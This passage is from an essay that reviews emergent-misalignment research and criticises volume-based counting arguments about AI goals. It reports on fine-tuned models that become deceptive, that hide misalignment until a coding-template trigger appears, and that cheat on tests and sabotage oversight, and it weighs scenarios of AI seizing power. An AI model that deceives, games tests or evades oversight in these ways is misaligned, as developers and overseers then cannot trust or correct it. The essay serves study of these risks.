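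According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that adding one direction made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Models trained on different bad datasets also had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). This is good evidence that several bad traits can share one internal cause.

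### Persona features and persona vectors

To find out what such directions represent, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction, so that only a few are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They then compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data.

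First they ran both versions on 44 test prompts and picked 1,000 candidates from the features that had become more active. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and graded the answers. This left the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. Finally, they looked at which texts activated each feature.

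The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. Several other features involved sarcasm and satire. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad code or bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other traits.

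Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and subtracting them from misaligned models reduced misalignment. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

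The ten features have different effects, however. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets also misbehaved in different ways.

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in work at Anthropic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as being evil, and automatically produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much the model then showed the trait.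 They proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

A persona vector describes one trait, so it can't by itself show how many traits vary independently. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the activations of models playing 275 roles and looked for the main directions along which they varied. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that four directions accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The first direction separated roles like consultant and reviewer from roles like ghost and leviathan. A similar analysis of traits put "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

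It is fairer to compare Gemma's four directions with 274, the most directions along which 275 roles can vary, than with the roughly 4,000 numbers in its activations. Needing 19 directions to explain 70% of the variance still leaves a lot of freedom. As in the survey study, these are also only roles that one model plays.

### Older work on fine-tuning

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can succeed with few adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze the weights of a model called RoBERTa and allowed training to change them only along a small set of random directions:

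$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of numbers that training can adjust, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that turns changes in $z$ into changes in all the weights. With 200 numbers in $z$, the model reached 90% of its full performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

This intrinsic dimension measures how many adjustable directions training needs to learn one task, not how many ways an AI's values can differ. Two hundred directions might be enough to teach honesty and another 200 enough to teach cruelty, with no connection between the two traits. The result makes it less surprising that a small internal change can alter a model's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether traits move together.

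### Measuring the package

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured that more directly. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination, hostility to humans and help with weapons of mass destruction. The test had 3,202 items, and they left out any whose subject matched the fine-tuning data. If $r_0$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_1$ the rate afterwards, the shift is

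$$\Delta = \frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}$$

A shift of 0 means no change and a shift of 1 means the model always shows the behaviour. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad data and −0.023 after training on matched harmless data.

The participation ratio of the eight shifts was 1.63 out of a possible 8. Shuffling the data to break any links between behaviours raised the ratio to 7.38. One component accounted for 77.5% of the variance and raised all eight behaviours together.

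This is the clearest evidence that misaligned traits shift together. However, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average shift for each dataset before calculating the ratio, so the remaining variation comes from differences between models trained on the same data. Some models were much easier to corrupt than others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Comparing a model that changes a lot on every trait with one that barely changes on any will produce a large shared component. Retraining one model many times might reveal more independent variation.

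To see what a participation ratio near 1.63 would mean for the target, suppose an AI has eight normally distributed traits, each with a 90% chance of being on the acceptable side of some threshold. If every pair of traits has a correlation of 0.75, the participation ratio is 1.62.

| Outcome | Independent traits | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight acceptable | 43% | about 73% |
| All eight unacceptable | 1 in 100 million | about 1.5% |

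The correlation makes a fully acceptable AI much more likely, because developers who get one trait right will probably get the others right too. It also makes a thoroughly bad AI more than a million times as likely. If traits were independent, an AI that lies might still refuse to hurt anyone, but that safeguard is weaker if the same cause can remove both its honesty and its refusal to do harm.

Fine-tuning can change many traits together. A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) summarises research in which a model learned this narrow solution only when researchers added a penalty during training. Without the penalty, the model became broadly misaligned, a solution that was more stable and efficient. Developers could therefore unintentionally change many traits by training a model on a small amount of carelessly chosen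 data.

It's less clear how easily a small amount of good training data reverses misalignment. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of correct health advice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw something similar in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples realigned the model, and it then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

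### Traits that don't come with the package

Deception fits the package least well. In Domingues and colleagues' analysis, it dominated the second component, which accounted for another 9.8% of the variance. They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2, and the largest difference was most often in deception. This is a problem for anyone relying on the package, because an AI that follows instructions and accepts correction needs to be honest.

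Even before fine-tuning, the eight models almost never expressed hostility to humans (0.6% or less) but gave deceptive answers on 40% to 70% of the deception items. The tests differ in difficulty, so these rates aren't directly comparable. Still, ordinary post-training had not instilled every good trait to the same degree.

The shared direction is also less universal than it first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues extracted directions from copies of Olmo trained on different bad datasets. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.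 *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that each domain had its own misalignment features, though it studied a different way of causing misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), misalignment came back through other directions after researchers blocked some of the features behind it.

Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment spreads outward from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models just told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil character. If the effects of good training also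 weaken with distance, a model's good traits could vary together in familiar situations and independently in unfamiliar ones.

### Hidden triggers and missing goals

A model can also pass the usual tests and still have the linked misaligned traits. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the data. When they told the model to write its answers inside a coding template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. A search for directions that used only the standard questions would have found almost no misalignment to explain.

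The choice of questions matters for the features too. Wang and colleagues selected theirs partly by how strongly they changed answers to 44 prompts, chosen because they might draw out misaligned behaviour. A few directions can explain most of the differences on a test like that without determining what the model does when it has new options. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained models to cheat on coding tests. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

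The experiments also mostly test what models write in response to a prompt. A model that recommends robbing a bank isn't planning a robbery, and none of this work shows that a misaligned model pursues a goal over a long period. Wang and colleagues describe the toxic persona's answers as those of a "comically evil character". The small-target argument is about what an AI would do with real power, and playing a villain in short answers is weak evidence about that.

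## From volume to probability

The small-target argument holds that a future AI is unlikely to have acceptable goals because few possible goals are acceptable. This follows if the prior over goals is uniform, an assumption people usually defend by saying that we don't know which goals training favours. The argument is appealing because experiments on current models give only hints about what a future AI will want.

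### Indifference and Bertrand's chords

This defence relies on the principle of indifference, which often gives sensible answers. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder and the detective has no clues, she can reasonably give each resident a 0.1% chance of being the murderer. The principle works here because everyone agrees that she should count residents, but it breaks down when there are several reasonable things to count.

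The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is chosen at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

If the circle has radius 1, a chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length $2\sqrt{1-d^2}$, and the triangle's sides have length $\sqrt{3}$. So the chord is longer than a side exactly when $d$ is less than 1/2. The chance of that depends on how one picks the chord:

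- Pick two points on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc opposite the first. The answer is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Now $d$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer is 1/2.
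- Pick a point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is long enough if the point falls in the inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads its choices evenly over one thing, whether points on the circle, distances from the centre or points inside the circle, and an even spread over one of these is uneven over the others. The words "at random" don't specify which spread to use, but a description of the process that produces the chords would. If a machine spins a pointer twice and joins the two points, a third of its chords will be long, whatever anyone assumes about their distances from the centre.

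### Counting goals by description, behaviour and weights

The same thing happens with goals. Suppose an AI receives instructions both when people are watching and when they aren't. In each case it either follows them or doesn't, and only an AI that follows them in both is acceptable.

Counting behaviours, there are four possible patterns and one is acceptable, so the target volume is 25%.

Counting descriptions gives a smaller figure. An AI might follow instructions only when watched because it wants to gain trust, avoid retraining, or earn a high score, for example. Suppose someone lists seven such goals, plus one goal each for following instructions always, never, and only when unwatched. Then one of the ten descriptions, following instructions always, is acceptable.

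The acceptable share is larger when measured over settings of the network's weights. Suppose the AI has just two weights, $u$ and $v$, each between −1 and 1. It follows instructions when unwatched if $u>0$, and when watched if $u+v>0$. Half of all settings have a positive $u$, and three quarters of those also have a positive $u+v$, so the AI follows instructions in both cases in 37.5% of settings.

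Now suppose training establishes that the AI follows instructions when watched, which eliminates every goal that would make it do otherwise.

| What we count | Acceptable share before training | Acceptable share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 10% | 12.5% |
| Behaviours | 25% | 50% |
| Weights | 37.5% | 75% |

The evidence raised all three figures, but it also pushed them further apart.

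Counting by behaviour has another problem, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates with 1,000 ravens. Suppose ravens can be black or white and the first 100 we see are black. If every way of colouring the other 900 is equally likely, the chance that they are all black is $1/2^{900}$, or about 1 in $10^{271}$, and the next raven is as likely to be white as black. However many ravens we saw, we would learn nothing about the rest. Schwarz concludes that this simple kind of indifference is incompatible with inductive reasoning.

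For an AI, the equivalent is to treat every pattern of behaviour across all situations as equally likely. A model that had followed instructions in a million tests would then have an even chance of disobeying in the next one. Neither optimists nor pessimists can accept this, because a million cases of sabotage would also be no evidence of what the model would do next. Belrose and Pope use a related point against counting arguments for scheming.

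### Applying indifference only to what explains the rest

The philosopher Michael Huemer offers what he calls a partial solution in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). When the principle of indifference could apply to several variables, he would apply it to the one that explains the others.

Suppose a car covers 60 miles at a steady speed somewhere between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance that it was going faster than 45 is 1/2. But the trip took between 60 and 120 minutes, and going faster than 45 means taking less than 80. If all times are equally likely, the chance is 1/3. On Huemer's rule the answer is 1/2, because the speed explains the time.

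The rule also helps with the raven example. If an underlying tendency in the species explains the colours of individual birds, we should be indifferent about that tendency, for example by treating every possible number of black ravens, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely. After we see 100 black ravens, the chance that the next is black is then 101/102, or about 99%, and the chance that all 1,000 are black is about 10%. This lets us learn from experience, as Huemer intended.

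It does much less for the small-target argument. An AI's behaviour isn't basic, because its weights explain it. Its goals might explain its behaviour too, but they aren't basic either, since the weights give rise to them, and the starting weights, the data and the training algorithm together explain the final weights. So even a realist about goals can't use Huemer to justify spreading probability evenly over them.

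If we keep applying the rule, we arrive at the starting weights. Developers set those with a random number generator whose distribution they choose, so we hardly need a principle about ignorance to assign them probabilities. We still don't know how training turns starting weights into goals. It might lead nearly all of them to the same goal or to many different goals, and we can't tell which from the number of possible goals.

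Stopping at the final weights would still require choosing a range for them. If $v$ in the two-weight example can range from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the acceptable share after training drops from 75% to 52.5%.

### Simplicity and the choice of machine

Another repair gives up on equal probabilities and favours goals with short descriptions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, examines the most general version, which is due to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. It starts with a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. A function $f$ then gets the weight

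$$m_U(f)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=f}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum covers every program $q$ that makes $U$ compute $f$, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution. No program may be the opening part of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most one.

Program length depends on the machine, though it looks more objective than a choice between chords. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine, on which an endless run of zeros has a short program, with a "gruesome" one, on which ten zeros followed by endless ones has an even shorter program. A machine's built-in operations have short descriptions on that machine.

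Cross and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked how likely a value function that passes their tests is to be catastrophic. They considered a simplicity prior over these functions, and found that they could make the probability of any particular one as large or as small as they liked by changing the machine used to measure simplicity.

Here is one way to build such a machine. Take any universal machine $U$ and any catastrophic function $c$ that passes the test. Choose a number $n$, and let the new machine $U_n$ read each program like this:

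1. If the program starts with $n$ zeros, skip them and run the rest on $U$.
2. If a 1 turns up anywhere in the first $n$ digits, stop reading and output $c$.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with $n$ zeros in front. But the programs 1, 01, 001 and so on, up to length $n$, all output $c$, and together they have weight

$$\frac12+\frac14+\cdots+\frac1{2^n}=1-2^{-n}$$

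All other programs together have a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. So among the functions that pass the test, $c$ has a probability of at least $1-2^{-n}$, which is more than 99.9999% when $n=20$. If we build in a harmless function instead of $c$, the chance of catastrophe for the same $n$ falls below one in a million. Both priors favour short programs.

The obvious objection is that $U_n$ is rigged, since removing its special rule leaves a simpler machine that computes exactly as much. That's a decent reason not to use $U_n$, but it leaves many unrigged machines to choose from, and they also differ in which goals they give short descriptions. A programming language with a built-in command for "what people would want" would make human-friendly goals very short, and one could argue that a network trained on human writing resembles such a language. Whether it does depends on how training works,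 not on what simplicity means.

Cross and colleagues see this too, and say that a result would need a stronger assumption about the machine that a training process induces. *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic*, Cross's informal account of the work, suggests choosing a machine whose bias matches that of a real learning algorithm. This seems right to me as a research plan, but it means a simplicity prior can't stand in for knowledge of the training process.

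Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of a simple algorithm. In the first, the network's algorithm takes little code to rewrite in an ordinary programming language, but the amount depends on the language chosen. In the second, the algorithm uses few of the network's own weights, which avoids the arbitrary choice of language. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, since that would make "simpler goals are more likely" true by definition.

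He estimates how many extra weights a model needs to have a complex goal instead of a simple one. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million weights on average. But a capable model needs those concepts anyway to understand the world, so making one of them its goal may require only a pointer to it. Even with $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, an efficient pointer averages no more than 50 bits. At one weight per bit, a complex goal needs about 50 more weights than the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

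This undercuts the idea that human values are improbable just because a full description of them would be long. But needing a few extra weights can still make a function much less probable. Under the formula above, 50 extra bits make a function $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times less likely. Whether 50 weights matter depends on how strongly training favors functions that use fewer weights. Carlsmith treats his estimate as a rough guide to intuition.

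### What more data can settle

Defenders of simplicity priors reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence comes in. The shortest programs for the same output on two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant, so the probabilities that the two priors give a sequence differ by at most a fixed factor. Neth explains that the predictions of any two such priors therefore almost surely converge as they are updated on more of the same sequence.

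In the rigged machine with $n=20$, the catastrophic function $c$ starts with odds of roughly a million to one in its favour. Suppose testers can put the AI in situations where $c$ would cause visible misbehaviour half the time. Each time the AI behaves well, the odds for $c$ halve, so about 20 good results make them roughly even.

However, test results change the odds only if the goals would lead to different behaviour. If $c$ would lead the AI to behave perfectly in every test, a million good results leave the odds unchanged. Cross and colleagues' question is already of this kind, because they compare only functions that have passed the test. In their continuous worlds, a function with a thin enough spike always passes, and somebody can choose a machine that favours it.

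Another problem is that convergence happens in the limit, and Neth points out that this leaves open what the predictions will be after any finite amount of data. Before an AI gets its first real chance to seize power, developers need to know what it will do.

Neth's main argument is that two computable approximations of Solomonoff's prior may never converge. Any real reasoner has to use such an approximation, because no algorithm can calculate the prior exactly. For any computable rule that predicts the next digit of a sequence, one can write a program that always produces the digit to which the rule gives the lower probability. The rule then gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, even though a simple program generates it. Different approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the same evidence may increase their disagreement.

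### Why the choice of space might not matter

The best defence of the volume step accepts most of this. In a 2026 online discussion of Bertrand's paradox and AI goals, one participant argued that nobody has to find the correct space, because friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space not deliberately built around human values. The participant imagined every possible setting of the weights in a language model with a quadrillion layers, and argued that some settings would produce a superintelligence but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly.

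This is a good argument. Bertrand's three answers all lie between 1/4 and 1/2. If they had been one in a billion, one in a trillion and one in a quadrillion, a gambler considering a bet on a long chord wouldn't care which was right. The critic in the exchange objected that this is itself a counting argument, since "almost any space" needs a measure over spaces. That is formally correct, but it's still hard to think of a space, described without mentioning people, in which concern for people fills a large share, so if an AI turns out friendly, some process must have selected for it.

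The defence doesn't tell us how likely such a process is. The same participant offered some estimates, describing them as the first numbers that came to mind. They put the chance of being friendly at 1 in $10^{9999}$ for a random superintelligent network, about 20% for one that developers built from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after post-training. On these figures, knowing that developers built the network from a pretrained model raises the chance by a factor of about $10^{9998}$. The participant also concluded that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training.

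The critic replied by considering every DNA sequence that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, because most would be little more than blobs of brain. Someone reasoning from volume would expect intelligent animals to be legless, but evolution has produced a great many with legs.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that creationists make the same mistake when they claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. They calculate the chance of the whole protein appearing at once and ignore the small steps that lead to it. Gyges compares this to claiming that people can't live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Working designs also tend to resemble other working designs. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolution can easily turn one into the other,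 though it would practically never assemble either from scratch. Gyges thinks AI developers likewise start from human data and existing models and search for designs near them.

Legs, like Yudkowsky's Corolla, show that selection can hit a tiny target, but they don't show that training will hit acceptable goals in the same way. Legs help an animal survive, so natural selection acts on them directly, whereas training acts on an AI's behaviour, and an AI can behave well for bad reasons. The result of selection also depends on the environment. Dolphins, for example, are intelligent, but their ancestors lost their hind legs after returning to the sea. The critic accepted that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

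### Splitting the probability

The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of goal space, and a formula can keep the parts separate. Let $H$ be the set of goals close to human concepts. Every goal is either in $H$ or outside it, so

$$P(\text{acceptable})=P(H)\,P(\text{acceptable}\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{not }H)$$

Write $w$ for the probability that training lands in $H$, $a$ for the chance that a goal in $H$ is acceptable, and $b$ for the same chance outside $H$. Then

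$$P(\text{acceptable})=w\cdot a+(1-w)\cdot b$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.5, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is one in a billion. The first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.0000000005, so the answer is 10%. If $b$ were one in $10^{9999}$ or zero, the answer would still be 10%.

| $w$ | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of an acceptable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $10^{-9}$ | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | $10^{-9}$ | 18% |
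| 0.5 | 0.8 | $10^{-9}$ | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.2% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.2 | $10^{-9}$ | about 1 in 830 million |

If the target is tiny, that limits how large $b$ can be, as long as training doesn't favour acceptable goals in the parts of the space far from human concepts. This assumption is reasonable, because it's hard to see why training would favour them there. But $b$ visibly changes the result only in the last row, where training almost never lands near human concepts. In the other rows, the dispute is about the values of $w$ and $a$.

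Someone who thinks the chance of an acceptable goal is below 1% therefore has to argue that $w\cdot a$ is below 0.01. If $a$ is 0.2, $w$ must be below 5%. Gyges quotes a claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". For that to be true, $w\cdot a$ would have to be close to zero for every possible training process, which the volume of the target cannot establish. Even a 1% credence that training lands in $H$, with $a$ at 0.2, gives a 0.2% chance of an acceptable goal.

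Pessimists can also argue that $a$ is low. A desire for human approval is close to human concepts, but an AI that pursued it without limit might deceive or control people to get it. Value fragility also lowers $a$ if it holds for an AI's role. Pessimists can even repeat the small-target argument inside $H$ by claiming that most goals near human concepts are unacceptable. But that claim requires a measure on $H$, so Bertrand's problem arises again.

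Both $w$ and $a$ also depend on where we draw the boundary of $H$. A wider boundary raises $w$ by including more goals, but lowers $a$ because many of the added goals will be bad. Moving from $w = 0.5$ and $a = 0.2$ to $w = 0.8$ and $a = 0.125$ leaves their product at 10%, so two people can agree about the danger even if they use different values of $w$.

The critic in the online exchange preferred to leave the probability open, given how little anyone knows about the process. The other participant proposed a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs a cent if it doesn't, and argued that anyone who would take it has some probability in mind. The critic replied that one can accept lopsided bets and still refuse close ones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly argues that policymakers and risk analysts needn't ask only for probabilities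 when there is so little empirical evidence.

One alternative is to put ranges into the formula. If $w$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, and $a$ is between 0.05 and 0.8, the chance of an acceptable goal is between 0.5% and 72%. Shrinking the target outside $H$ doesn't narrow that range, but evidence about what training produces could.

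## What distribution training puts on functions

Researchers can more easily gather evidence about the functions training produces than about the goals it produces, because they can check a network's outputs even when they can't read its goals. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. An enormous number of functions fit any given set of training data but give different outputs on other inputs. Networks are useful outside their training data, which they wouldn't be if training drew evenly from all the functions that fit it.

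### Adding four-digit numbers

Belrose and Pope's example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can take 10,000 values, so there are 100 million possible problems, and the answers run from 0 to 19,998. A function for this task is a table with an answer, right or wrong, for every problem. The number of possible tables is

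$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The training data contained 992 problems. About $10^{430,096,561}$ tables give the right answer to all of them, so the data left nearly everything open. If we pick one of these tables evenly at random, it has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right about each new problem. The chance that it is right about at least half of them is roughly

$$2^{100{,}000{,}000}\times 19{,}999^{-50{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{-185{,}000{,}000}$$

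The first factor approximates the number of ways to choose which half it gets right.

Trained networks generalize, meaning that they also do well on problems outside their training data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse, as long as researchers adjust the starting weights and the learning rate to the width. If training drew evenly from the functions that fit its data, larger networks would do worse, because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones are bad.

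Belrose and Pope wrote the example as a parody of a counting argument for scheming. Some commenters replied that it counts the wrong things, because simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do. The example refutes the idea that training draws evenly from tables, but an even draw from weight settings could still produce networks that generalize.

### From weights to functions

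The link between the two is the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network computes with those weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, introduced it to explain why networks generalize. The map is many-to-one, so some functions have far more settings than others. If we choose the weights at random, as developers do before training starts, each function $f$ has a probability

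$$P(f)=\Pr(\text{random weights compute } f)$$

One example is a tiny network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2>0$ and 0 otherwise. Its two weights are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

| Weights | Inputs that give 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1/4 |
| Both negative | None | 1/4 |
| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and smaller in size | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/8 |
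| $w_1$ positive, $w_2$ negative and larger in size | (1,0) | 1/8 |
| $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and smaller in size | (0,1), (1,1) | 1/8 |
| $w_2$ positive, $w_1$ negative and larger in size | (0,1) | 1/8 |

Drawing the weights at random makes two of the six functions twice as likely as the others, whereas a uniform draw over the functions would give each a probability of 1/6.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, that for networks of this type with $n$ inputs, the number of input patterns that give 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2^n-1$. Only one function gives 1 for no pattern, so with seven inputs that function has a probability of 1/128. A vast number of functions give 1 for exactly 64 patterns, and together they also have a probability of 1/128. Mingard and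 colleagues also proved that in infinitely wide networks, adding layers strengthens this bias toward functions that give nearly the same output for every input.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had measured the bias in a larger network, with seven inputs and two inner layers of 40 units. Seven inputs allow 128 patterns and so $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible functions, nearly all of which the network can compute. They sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights. Some functions turned up over and over, though if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, which gives the top function about 1%. Extending this pattern to all the functions, they estimated that the probabilities of the most and least likely differ by 39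 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple. An argument from information theory puts a ceiling on each function's probability:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the function's complexity, measured by how far a compression method can shrink its table, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. Each extra unit of complexity divides the upper bound by $2^a$. The same network generalized worse when learning more complicated functions.

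Mingard and colleagues note that the proof of this ceiling applies to an ideal measure of complexity that no algorithm can calculate. The proof also shows only that any bias must favour simple functions, not why networks have a bias at all. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by some of the same researchers, studied similar small networks and separated the roles of architecture, training algorithm and data. Generalization got worse when the researchers moved networks into a regime with a weaker bias, which is better evidence that the bias matters than a correlation would be.

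These results remove one difficulty with simplicity priors, which is that someone has to choose the machine used to measure simplicity. In a neural network, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine which functions are probable. But the functions that are simple for a network may not be the ones people would call simple, or the ones they want.

### Bad solutions next to good ones

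Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but misclassify new examples, so an inability to compute such functions doesn't explain why networks generalize. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by training networks to classify the training data correctly while misclassifying a second set of examples of the same kind, a method called poisoning.

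On a simple task with two intertwined spirals of points, they started the poisoned training from many places along the path of ordinary training. Near each place they found weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new points, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training passed by all of these weights and ended at 98.5% on new points. On photographs of house numbers, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights both classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary one got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one got 28.2%.

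Huang and colleagues think training misses the bad solutions because they occupy so little volume. They measured the region around each solution in which the network still fits its training data, and found that for house numbers the good regions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region only 9% wider in every direction has about $10^{10,000}$ times the volume. The same arithmetic makes a target with many requirements tiny, and in these experiments it makes the regions around bad functions tiny compared with those around good ones.

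### Three sources of selection

Three things decide which function a finished network computes:

- The architecture and the random starting weights give every function a probability before the network sees any data.
- The training data eliminate functions that don't fit.
- Gradient descent follows a particular path through the weights, and may reach some of the remaining functions more easily than others.

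Suppose for a moment that the path makes no difference. Training then amounts to drawing random weights until some of them fit the data $S$, and a function that fits has probability

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. In the two-input network, let the data be a single example, that (1,0) should give 1. Three functions fit, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Two of them also give 1 for (1,1), so the network will do so with probability 3/4. Had we drawn evenly from all possible tables, the example would have told us nothing about (1,1), just as the first 100 ravens told us nothing about the next.

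To bring the path back in, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, compare two regions of weights, $A$ and $B$, that both fit the data:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{\text{volume of }A}{\text{volume of }B}\times\frac{\text{average density in }A}{\text{average density in }B}$$

Volume here means probability under the starting distribution. Density is the ratio of how often training ends at a given setting to how often the starting distribution produces it. If $A$ has 1,000 times the volume of $B$, but the density is ten times as high in $B$, then training is 100 times as likely to end in $A$ as in $B$.

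Scherlis and Belrose doubt that the density is the same everywhere that the network fits equally well, since gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. They suggest only that the volume ratio usually matters more than differences in density. In an early check on their seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of training finding a function was close to the probability that random weights fitting the data would compute it, with some scatter. The check covered one small network learning one function, and they had to use variants of gradient descent because the plain version never fitted the data completely.

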